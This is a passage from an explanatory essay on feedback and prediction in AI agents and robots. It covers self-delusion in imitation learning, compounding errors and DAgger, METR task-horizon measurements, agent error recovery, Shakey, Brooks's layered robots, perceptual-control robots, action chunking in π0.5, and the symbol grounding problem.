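Then the model has to play by itself. It has not been told where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. In its record of the game, this choice looks exactly like an expert's. If the model applies the same formula, the probability it assigns to the prize being in box 1 jumps to 100% before anyone has opened the box.

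The belief should have stayed at 0.5, because a random choice carries no information about the prize. The correct calculation uses the model's own chance of choosing box 1, which is 0.5 wherever the prize is:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken belief a delusion. It arises because the hidden fact influenced the expert's choices but doesn't influence the model's. To prevent it, they treat the model's own actions as interventions, so the model learns from the effects of its actions and not from the fact that it chose them.

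Opening the box ends the delusion in this game, but in a longer game the delusion can persist despite much contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a model playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model counts its own play as an expert's, then playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6 (0.6/0.1). A play that pays nothing should divide those odds by 3 (0.75/0.25), so each losing play on machine 3 doubles them overall.

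| Losing plays on machine 3 | Belief that it is the best, if own play counts as evidence | Belief if own play doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

In one simulated run, the deluded model played machine 3 nineteen times out of twenty, although that machine paid out only five times, and never tried the best machine. It found the best machine in one of the three runs. The version that treated its plays as interventions tried more machines early on and had mostly settled on the best one by the end of each run.

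Language models face a version of this problem because the text they continue contains their own earlier output as well as other people's words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu, so a model trained on their writing learns to treat such a statement as evidence, even when the statement is its own guess.

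Brains seem to have a safeguard against this, since they can cancel out sensations that their own movements cause. The motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command, called an efference copy, and researchers suspect that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to train the safeguard into a model. The model makes its own choice, an expert then reveals the right one, and the training program penalises the model for giving the right choice a low probability. The game continues from the model's choice, so the model's input often includes its own wrong choices, and it learns not to treat its choices as evidence. This method needs an expert who is present during training. Records alone aren't enough, however many there are, because if the model opens box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1, the record doesn't show what follows.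 A record in which the expert opened box 2 can't fill the gap, because it comes from a game with the prize in a different place.

This matters less in practice when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact, and Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations are informative enough. If a coding agent runs its tests after every edit, the results soon show whether its guess about the date format was right. An agent that writes a long report from a wrong assumption, with nothing to check it against, is much closer to the case of the two boxes.

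### Errors that compound

A model can also fail when the expert has no hidden knowledge. For example, a network might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver keeps the car near the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show a car near the verge or how to bring it back. If the network makes a small mistake and drifts towards the verge, it has few examples to draw on and will probably make another mistake.

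Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice in the situations that the expert meets, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If each step costs at most 1, then a learner trained only on records does worse than the expert by at most

εT²

A mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and it can spoil up to T steps, so T appears twice. A learner that has an error rate of ε in the situations it gets itself into, which usually takes interactive training, does worse by at most

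uεT

Here u is the extra cost of a single mistake if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bounds are 100 and 1.

A bound of 100 on a task of 100 steps guarantees nothing, since it allows the learner to fail at every step. The typical result would be better. If a learner never recovers from its first mistake, its chance of still being on track after t steps is 0.99 to the power t, and the expected number of steps off track is about 37, which is still much worse than 1.

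*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method, DAgger, that achieves the better bound. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. It then acts by itself while the expert notes the right action for each situation the learner reaches. The training program adds these notes to the recordings, retrains the learner on everything, and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the data include many examples of a car near the verge and the steering that brings it back, so the learner can train on corrections. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

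The gain depends on u staying small, which requires mistakes to be recoverable. A driver can return a drifting car to its lane in a second or two, but can do nothing once it has gone off a cliff. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case no method can keep error from growing with the square of the task's length, even if the learner may question the expert throughout. The proof uses specially constructed tasks, so interactive training may still help on others, but it does show that such training can't substitute for being able to recover from mistakes.

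The steering network drifts because it copies the driver imperfectly, so better copying would fix the problem. The delusion in the box game would remain even with perfect copying, because the records don't contain the expert's knowledge. Ortega and colleagues draw this distinction between their method and DAgger, although both need an expert to comment on what the learner does.

### What a passive learner can pick up

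*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained only on records can learn to act effectively if the records show people finding things out. The arguments above might suggest that this is impossible.

Their simplest experiment used five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The pattern of influence changed in every game. The player had five turns to set variables and watch the effect on the rest, then had to make one named variable as high as possible. An expert program set each variable once, worked out the pattern and picked the best move. A network learned by imitating the expert's recorded games, without playing any itself.

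In those records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network play games in which D was the main influence on E. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever move had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, the network also experimented correctly on combinations of variables that were not tested in its training records.

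The researchers tried something similar with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next token. In a text puzzle, an object's colour, shape or texture determined the reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which feature mattered. Four worked examples covered two of these features. Chinchilla could then solve puzzles in which the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

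This is consistent with the result about the boxes. The expert in the box game acted on private knowledge, whereas Lampinen's expert started out ignorant and gathered its information in full view, so copying its behaviour includes copying how it gathered information. Much of what people write resembles one of these two cases. An encyclopedia entry, like the box expert, gives the answer without showing how anyone found it, while a programmer's account of tracking down a bug records the wrong guesses and the tests that exposed them. Lampinen and colleagues also note that the results of experiments are still experimental data, not just observations, when a model reads about them.

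The study has limits that matter for the comparison with control. The networks had to be able to act at test time, because watching alone wasn't enough. The systems they explored had only a few variables and no cycles, so they contained no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether the result would carry over to more complex systems, and expect models that also practise actively to develop more robust strategies.

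### Learning from its own actions

Developers now supply that practice through reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, a program scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Unlike in pretraining, the model trains on situations that its own mistakes led to.

Training on the score also works against delusions. In the slot-machine game, a model that sticks with a bad machine for twenty plays can expect five wins, while one that sticks with the best machine can expect fifteen. Training therefore favours habits that find the better machine, even without an expert to identify it.

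The method needs a score that a program can calculate reliably, just as a feedback loop needs a sensor. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, contrasts these fields with choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

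### How long a task can an agent finish?

If errors compound, agents should do much worse as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes.

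When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

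Suppose that each hour of human work corresponds to 100 steps by the agent, and that any mistake ruins the task. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would then have to complete 2,700 steps without error half the time, so it could make only about one mistake per 3,900 steps. Either the agents are that accurate or, more plausibly, they notice and repair many of their mistakes. METR's original paper attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

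This is strong evidence against the idea that systems built on next-token prediction must fail on long tasks. It is weaker evidence about what pretraining can do alone, because developers have also trained these models extensively on their own actions.

The exact figures are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal doublings also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30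 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Performance is also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But this is changing too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar."

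Agents do worse on the jobs that employees give them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. For tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizon for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. The ratio is still 33 when the same models are compared, although the extrapolation isn't METR's own measurement.

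Compounding error alone doesn't explain the 12-minute figure. If agents made fatal mistakes at a steady rate, one that completed 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks would complete only 3.5 per cent of three-hour tasks (0.8 to the power 15). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The two figures may not count success in the same way, but the difference is so large that much of the failure must come from something other than length, such as unclear instructions or a type of work the agents are bad at. The article's other figures also support this, since the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

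### When an agent notices its mistake

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verify-Backtrack Loop* that long tasks are difficult mainly because agents struggle to recover from errors, not because the tasks are long. The newest studies suggest that agents recover fairly well when they receive a signal that they have made an error.

*ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a persistent survival game where they had to find food, build, make things and fight. Every agent that ran low on food eventually foraged and ate. Every agent that chose a forbidden building site eventually found a permitted one. All but one of the agents that ran short of materials or suffered setbacks in combat later succeeded. The weaker agents often just repeated a command until it worked. But the agents struggled to prepare for later stages before anything had gone wrong, and they forgot details or left out the last steps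 of a plan.

This is roughly what we would expect from a system that corrects errors it can detect. Low food is what Cisek calls an impetus, like hunger. A forgotten last step produces no signal, so the agent must either predict that the step will matter or habitually check the plan.

Without an outside signal, agents have to find their own mistakes, and they are worse at that. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by rereading it, and can make it worse. It describes an "accuracy-correction paradox" from a 2025 comparison of three older models. The weakest answered 66 per cent of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8 per cent of its errors, or about 9 of 34 for every 100 questions. The strongest answered 94 per cent correctly but fixed only 16.7 per cent of its errors, or 1 of 6. The strongest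 model's few errors were presumably the hard ones, which makes the result less paradoxical.

An agent's earlier mistakes can also cause new ones by staying in the text it reads. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. Its researchers examined failed attempts at three sets of tasks and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20 per cent of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). They acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong was subjective. Careless text usually continues carelessly, so the model may treat its own errors as a sign that it is continuing a careless text, which resembles the delusions that Ortega and colleagues described. The new errors could also have a simpler cause, such as a plan that depends on a wrong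 result.

One remedy is to let the agent return to an earlier point after a failure. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the agent's text and its working environment at intervals, so the agent can restore both while keeping what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models. In Ross and Bagnell's terms, it keeps u small by making mistakes reversible. It only works where software can restore the environment, such as a folder of code, so it can't recall a sent email.

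Liu and colleagues change how the agent decides what to retry. Suppose an agent's goal is to heat soup and its current step is to open the microwave, but the kitchen has no microwave. Trying other ways to complete that step won't help. Their system keeps an explicit stack of goals, works out which one has failed, and can return to the goal above it, so the agent might then try the stove. A higher loop in Powers's hierarchy does much the same when it gives a lower loop a new reference value.

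*ReflectPO* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train agents to detect errors without anyone pointing them out. The trained agents could find and recover from their own errors "to some extent". Agents across the field seem to have the same partial ability. According to *The Horizon Gap*, researchers have put far more work into adding agents and structure than into improving a single agent's ability to correct itself.

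### Building action into the model

Some researchers think these repairs leave the basic problem in place. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model has only "pseudo-actions", because the network that predicts text also produces the commands, as if they were more text. They object that this mixes up what the system senses with what it does. It also creates a conflict in training, because teaching the model to act makes it a less accurate predictor. For example, if developers reward it for polite replies, its replies become a worse guide to how people really write.

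Rao and colleagues propose two kinds of network, arranged in several levels. A world model predicts what the system will sense next, given its current situation and an action. Separate policy networks choose the actions, which may be external, such as using a tool, or internal, such as searching memory. Each policy network sends the world model a copy of the chosen action, called an efference copy. In their example of shopping for avocados, the world model would learn how a ripe avocado feels when pressed, and the policy network would choose to press it. If the task changed to sorting avocados, the system could keep the world model and learn only a new policy.

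The efference copies address part of the problem that Ortega and colleagues identified, because the world model's input would always show which events the system itself had caused. They wouldn't be enough alone, because a policy network that learned only from experts with private information would still lack that information, and a system trained on good driving would still have few examples of cars near the verge.

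Agents whose words and commands come from the same network already complete software tasks that take people more than a day, which is the main reason to doubt that separate networks are necessary. These agents have a partial substitute for an efference copy, because the software can mark which parts of the text the model wrote, and practice on its own actions can teach the model to treat those parts differently. Separate networks might still learn a new task from less practice. Researchers could test this by training both designs on the same data with the same amount of computing, then changing the goal but not the environment and comparing how much practice each needs.

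## Robots that plan ahead and robots that correct as they move

A coding agent can spend a minute on its next edit because the files don't change in the meantime. But objects can fall, roll or get in a robot's way while its program is still running, so its builders have to decide how much it should plan before it moves and how much it should correct as it moves.

### Shakey

The best-known robot built on the sense-think-act sequence is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute worked on from 1966 to 1972. It was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a rangefinder and seven wire "whiskers" that detected contact. A radio link connected it to a computer too large for it to carry. In *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) call it revolutionary that one machine perceived its world, planned how to reach a goal and carried out the plan.

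Shakey's program stored a description of the robot's surroundings as a list of logical statements, such as where a box was or that a doorway was clear. Raphael, Duda and colleagues report in *Research and Applications* that the list started with 170 statements, which was large for its time. A planning program called STRIPS also had a description of each action. Going through a doorway, for example, required the robot to be next to a clear doorway and left it in the next room. STRIPS looked for an action that would produce the goal, then for actions that would make that one possible, and so on.

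Raphael and colleagues describe a demonstration they were planning and the results they expected. An operator types an instruction to block a certain door with box 2. STRIPS produces a plan with five actions: go to the first doorway, go through it, go to a second doorway, go through that, and push the box in front of the door. While the robot, Shakey, is in the middle room, the experimenters put another box in front of the second doorway. Shakey takes a picture of the box, works out its size and position, and adds it to a list of objects. The next action is now impossible, so a supervising program looks for another way to fill in the same general plan and finds a route through a different room.

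Shakey therefore used feedback mostly between actions. To reach a spot, the robot turned to face it and rolled forward by a calculated distance. If its heading was off by 1 degree, a roll of 6 metres would leave it about 10 centimetres to one side. The robot stopped if a whisker touched something, but otherwise the program dealt with errors after the movement. After each movement, the program raised its estimate of the likely position error. When the estimate got too large, it photographed a landmark such as a doorjamb and recalculated the robot's position.

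Raphael and colleagues write that the robot "moves very slowly", and it needed carefully prepared rooms. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints a description of an early set-up in which the builders painted every object red, grey or white, chose floor tiles with no visible markings and used lighting that almost eliminated shadows. For the planned demonstration, the list of statements recorded the contents of every room but one as known. The program allowed for new objects only in that room, so the robot would probably not have detected a box moved in any other room until a whisker touched it.

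### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks proposed doing without the list. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he argued that the design of standard computers had pushed AI researchers towards a particular model of thought, and that animal intelligence works completely differently. He also pointed out that Shakey and similar robots relied on outside computers and mostly static surroundings.

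In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) instead divided a robot's program into "activity producers" that run at the same time. Each one connects sensing directly to action and exchanges little information with the others. For example, one producer might turn the robot away from anything close, while another heads for open space when nothing is close. If someone puts a box in the robot's path, the first producer turns the robot aside without needing a map that would have to be corrected. Brooks's robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices, which was a real advance on working among painted boxes on plain floors.

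Producers have difficulty with errands. The box that Shakey had to push was two rooms away, where no sensor could detect it, so a producer that responds only to what the robot senses now could not respond to it. A programmer could add a producer for that errand, with some memory of the route, but the next errand would need another one. Producers can also interfere with each other. Ten producers make 45 pairs that might drive the wheels in different directions, and twenty make 190.

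In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) granted that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. Later theorems by Richens and colleagues support Kirsh's argument for agents with many goals that take many steps, but do not rule out robots like Brooks's that only have to choose the next action well.

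### A robot made of feedback loops

Barter and Yin (2021) took a third approach in *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control*. Their four-legged robot has twelve joints, controlled by a four-level hierarchy of feedback loops of the kind Powers described.

| Level | Controlled variables | What the output adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Distance and direction to a target | Reference values for the trunk's position and heading |
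| 3 | Position and tilt of the trunk, position of the feet | Reference values for the speed of each joint |
| 2 | Speed of each joint | Reference value for that joint's torque (turning force) |
| 1 | Torque at each joint | The motor |

The whole hierarchy runs about 230 times a second. Suppose the target is 1 metre ahead. The error at the top level gradually moves the reference value for the trunk's position forwards, and the legs on the ground push the trunk after it. The robot walks at about 8 centimetres per second, so the metre takes 12.5 seconds, or nearly 2,900 passes through the loop. If a rock tips the trunk, the tilt controllers start changing the joint speeds on the next pass, even though the program has no representation of the rock.

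The robot needed no training. Barter and Yin tested it in 37 sessions on loose or piled rocks, with 100 targets in all, and write that it reaches its targets reliably. They also switched off the controller for forward and backward tilt while the robot stepped in place. The trunk's tilt drifted, then returned to its reference value when they switched the controller back on. This is good evidence that the control loops were controlling the robot's posture.

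Some of their other claims go too far. They write that the robot doesn't need to compute forward kinematics, which means working out a limb's position from its joint angles, but the third level computes this using trigonometry and the known lengths of the legs. They also class robots trained by reinforcement learning as open loop, but a policy that reads the robot's sensors at every step and acts on them is closed loop, however it was trained. Their tests also don't show that feedback loops make a robot walk better than a trained policy does, because they tested only their own robot.

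The robot also has a narrow range of goals. It has no camera, and an experimenter supplies every target position. It tracks its position by adding up its own movements, so errors can build up, as Shakey's did between pictures. Barter and Yin say that more complex behaviour would require more levels and more sensors.

A robot arm built on the same theory gives better evidence of flexibility. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021) found that their arm reproduced features of human reaching, such as speed that rises and falls smoothly along a straight movement, even though they had not programmed a path for the hand. The arm also adapted without reprogramming when they blocked its wrist, tilted the writing surface, extended the hand with a tool or rotated the camera system. Its cheap parts limited its speed and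 precision.

Feedback control also works well in simple ball games. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games Using the Same Perceptual Control* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021) describes a closed-loop program that played two such games without practice, whereas reinforcement learning typically needs a great deal of it. But the designer of a paddle-game program can see in advance that it should control roughly the gap between the paddle and the ball. It is much harder to say which quantities someone keeps near which values while folding a crumpled shirt, and a robot made of hand-built feedback loops can't begin to fold one until somebody works this out.

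### How a robot foundation model moves an arm

Robot foundation models avoid the problem by learning from demonstrations. Most are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The company Physical Intelligence makes one called π0.5, which does tasks such as folding laundry and putting dishes in a sink.

The largest part of such a model is a vision-language network, trained on images and text from the internet, that processes the camera images and the instruction. The part that produces movements then starts with random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps, five in this case, until they form a sequence of 50 arm movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out 50 movements per second, so a full chunk lasts one second. At the lowest level, ordinary feedback controllers move each joint to the latest position in the sequence.

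The layers therefore run at very different rates. The joint controllers get a new position every 20 milliseconds. In the standard method, the robot carries out 25 movements, stops, and waits roughly 90 milliseconds for the next chunk, so the network gets a new view of the room only about 1.7 times a second. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) mentions other designs that split the model into a large, slow network for planning and a small, fast one for movement. These can react sooner, but they limit the size of the movement network and need their own training method.

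The division resembles the one in Powers's hierarchy, with slow loops above fast ones. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison with the brain, where control ranges from millisecond responses in the spinal cord to long-term planning in the cortex. They suggest that layered control could make robots more flexible and robust.

### What a chunk costs

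While the robot carries out a chunk, new camera images don't affect what it does, so its control is open-loop with respect to vision. The joint controllers still correct the joints, but if a cup slides away, the hand continues to where the cup was.

With the standard method, the arm can take nearly 0.7 seconds to respond if the cup slides just after the robot has taken its picture. The robot waits 0.09 seconds for the chunk, spends half a second carrying it out, takes another picture and waits another 0.09 seconds. A person following an unpredictable target responds in about 0.18 seconds, and Barter and Yin's robot completes a pass in about 4 milliseconds.

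Shorter chunks would allow faster reactions, but they make the movement less consistent. If demonstrators sometimes moved the hand over an obstacle and sometimes under it, one chunk might go over and the next, starting from slightly different images, might go under, so the arm would jerk from one path to the other. Averaging the chunks can make this worse. If one path passes 10 centimetres above the obstacle's centre and the other passes 10 centimetres below, the average goes straight into the obstacle.

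Engineers also can't make the network fast enough to avoid the problem. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls the time between an observation and the resulting actions the inference delay, and says it can't in practice fit within a single time step. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) reports a total delay of 139 milliseconds for a mobile robot and 108 for a stationary one. The network takes 97 milliseconds in both cases, and sending data and resizing images take up most of the rest.

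Physical Intelligence's earlier robots therefore paused between chunks and started each one from rest. The pauses wasted time and also caused errors. The demonstrations had no such pauses, so the network was acting in situations it had seldom trained on, like the steering network near the verge.

### Thinking while moving

Real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues propose, removes the pauses by having the network work out the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. This takes about six time steps. The robot makes six more movements from the old chunk in that time, so the method fixes the start of the new chunk to match them. The network then fills in the rest, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture.

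The old chunk also influences movements beyond the fixed ones, but less and less. Take a new chunk of 16 movements, of which the first four are fixed and the last five extend beyond the end of the old chunk. For the seven in between, a number c falls in equal steps from 7/8 to 1/8, and the weight given to the old chunk is

c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1)

| Movement in the new chunk | Weight given to the old chunk |
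|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.19 |
| 11 | 0.01 |
| 12 to 16 | 0 |

An arm that was going over the obstacle will therefore usually continue over it, but the network can still change the later movements in response to new images. The fixed movements are also rather like an efference copy, because they show the network what the robot will do before the new chunk can take effect.

Black and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable, folding clothes and making a bed. They ran 480 trials, totaling 28 hours of robot time. They also added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, so the network's output arrived up to about 16 steps late.

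The measure was throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, and the added delays didn't reduce it. The robot that paused between chunks got steadily worse as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks failed completely with the added delays, because the arms swung violently enough to trigger the robot's safety stop.

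Real-time chunking finished tasks sooner even with the pauses left out of the timing, apparently because it made fewer mistakes. It also succeeded clearly more often at lighting the candle, the only task the robot could not retry after failing.

These results show that a robot can move smoothly despite a long delay, but not that it can react quickly. If the network starts on a new chunk as soon as the last one is ready, something that happens just after the camera takes a picture can go without a response for 12 steps, or 0.24 seconds. With an added delay of 200 milliseconds, this rises to 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. The robot did so well despite that delay largely because blankets and dishes stay where they are until somebody moves them.

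Researchers were still working on this a year later. *πR²* (2026) describes the combined delay of a large network and its several adjustment steps as a limit on how often a robot can replan. It also discusses FASTER, a method that produces the first movements sooner but still bases a whole chunk on a single observation, so the robot can't respond to anything that happens during the chunk.

### Why fast ball games need prediction

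A table-tennis ball travelling at 8 metres per second crosses the 2.74-metre table in 0.34 seconds. A robot that carried out half a second of movements between pictures could miss the entire shot. Even with a delay of 108 milliseconds, every movement would rely on a picture taken when the ball was almost 90 centimetres further back. The robot therefore has to predict where the ball will be and update the prediction as new pictures arrive. The driver on the motorway needed prediction for the same reason.

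Black and colleagues tested their method on faster tasks in simulation, using 12 games that involved movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. They added random errors to every action so that the simulated machines had to keep correcting themselves. With real-time chunking, success rose steadily as the machines carried out fewer movements before replanning. Frequent feedback therefore helps, as long as each new plan fits the last one.

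Model predictive control, which Belousov's simulated fielder used to keep re-planning its run, is an older way to combine prediction with correction. Black and colleagues note that versions with learned components have worked in real time, but only in narrow areas. The method needs an explicit model of how things move and a formula for scoring each outcome. Both are fairly easy to supply for a ball in flight. Folding a shirt is harder, as it was for hand-built feedback loops, because someone has to specify in advance what counts as doing well.

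### What the designers supplied and what training supplied

| | Shakey | Barter and Yin's robot | π0.5 with real-time chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction during a movement | Stops on contact | About 230 times a second at every level | Joint controllers throughout, camera images with each new chunk |
| Source of the corrections | Programmers | Designers | Designers for the joints, training for the rest |
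| Source of the goal | An operator's typed instruction | An experimenter's target positions | A person's instruction |

π0.5 learned a kind of feedback in training that nobody wrote as a rule. Black and colleagues report that it is generally good at trying again after a failure. A robot that drops a sleeve and picks it up again is correcting an error, even if it takes a second or two. Physical Intelligence has since used reinforcement learning to improve its robots' success rate and speed on real tasks (November 2025).

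π0.5 lacks a reference value that someone can find and change. To make Barter and Yin's robot stand taller, an engineer changes one number, and the robot then holds the new height when pushed. In π0.5, no such number sets how flat a shirt should be after folding. To find out whether π0.5 controls flatness, someone has to crease the shirt while the robot is working and see whether it smooths the crease out. This is Powers's test for the controlled variable, and it works equally well on a machine that learned its skills.

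### An embodied Turing test

The Turing test evaluates a machine by its conversation. In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an embodied Turing test, which would evaluate an artificial animal by whether it deals with the physical world as skilfully as the real animal. To pass, a robot squirrel would have to move through trees as well as a real squirrel.

In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Zador recalled that early computer scientists wrongly expected chess to be hard and picking up a chess piece to be easy. He admitted that he had erred in the other direction by insisting, until the week he first tried ChatGPT, that a language model without experience of the physical world could never be any good.

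Aran Nayebi, who works on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, wants a test that also examines what happens inside the machine. He proposes comparing the activity of an artificial network with activity in a brain (Middlebrooks, 2025, *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*). The comparison has to allow for differences between brains of the same species. Nayebi considers embodiment the final goal, but thinks most of the major conceptual problems, such as planning and adapting to new situations, also arise for agents without bodies.

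A robot could cross a familiar branch by planning or by feedback, so a test of skill alone wouldn't show which it uses. The examiners would learn more by shaking the branch, adding weight to a leg or rotating the camera, as Matić and colleagues did with their robot arm. A robot running a fixed plan would fall, while a squirrel would probably adjust its grip and keep going.

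## Whether meaning requires a body and needs

Cisek thinks that meaning comes from needing to stay alive. A squirrel that falls out of a tree may be injured or killed, while a robot that falls only costs its owner money. He thinks a language model's words mean nothing to the model because it has no life to maintain.

### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose someone who knows no Hungarian tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Hungarian. The entry for *kutya* leads only to other Hungarian words. A patient learner could work out which words go together and still not know that *kutya* means "dog". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the name "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols connect to things in the world. This is a difficulty for the computational theory of mind, because the row of ones on the adding machine's tape stands for a number only if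 a person reads it that way.

Cisek's *Beyond the computer metaphor* treats the problem of meaning as an artificial mystery that arises when theorists ignore the closed loop. Animals controlled their hunger before they had any symbols. If a certain smell usually leads to food, it means something to the animal because it helps the animal end its hunger, and no outside reader has to interpret it. On this view, a symbol is a more abstract signal that an animal can use in the same way.

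A thermostat also uses a signal to control something, but few people would say that the signal means "cold" to the thermostat. Cisek can answer that the thermostat has no need for a warm room. But his account explains why a signal matters to an animal better than it explains exactly what the signal refers to. The smell could mean "fruit", "sugar" or "something to eat", and the animal would end its hunger equally well in each case.

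It is also unclear how much hunger and thirst can explain about the meaning of a word like "justice". Lynn, Loyall and Niehaus take the strong position that every goal is a refinement of keeping the body in working order, and that categories exist only relative to a goal. For example, a walker might treat a log as a seat when tired and as fuel when cold. But someone who wonders whether 91 is prime has no obvious bodily goal, and saying that the goal must somehow come from the body explains little.

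An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a mechanism, proposed by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, that could fill part of the gap. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly inborn steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. A person can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, even though the steering subsystem, which can produce something like shame, has no concept of a scientist.

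Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect learned concepts to inborn reactions. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and uses them to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as laughing or fleeing. Inputs that improve the prediction grow stronger and the others weaken, so the neurons for a learned concept can eventually set off an inborn reaction.

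The theory's details are largely untested, though some anatomy fits. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built many specific instincts there. But the theory only partly supports Cisek. In it, the learning subsystem gets the concept "scientist" by finding patterns in experience, and the instincts then make the concept matter. A language model could perhaps learn the concept without having anything that makes it matter.

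### The argument from passive models

*Generating meaning*, a 2024 paper by Pezzulo, Parr, Cisek, the philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, makes an argument about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. It starts from active inference, a theory in which the brain predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions come true. *Active inference goes to school* gives body temperature as an example. The body "expects" to be at about 37 degrees, so cold produces a prediction error, and the person acts to get warm. The expectation serves as a reference value.

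Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. Brains and generative AI systems both learn models that can generate predictions of what they receive.
2. An animal's model has to control the interactions that keep the animal alive, so it must capture how actions change what the animal senses.
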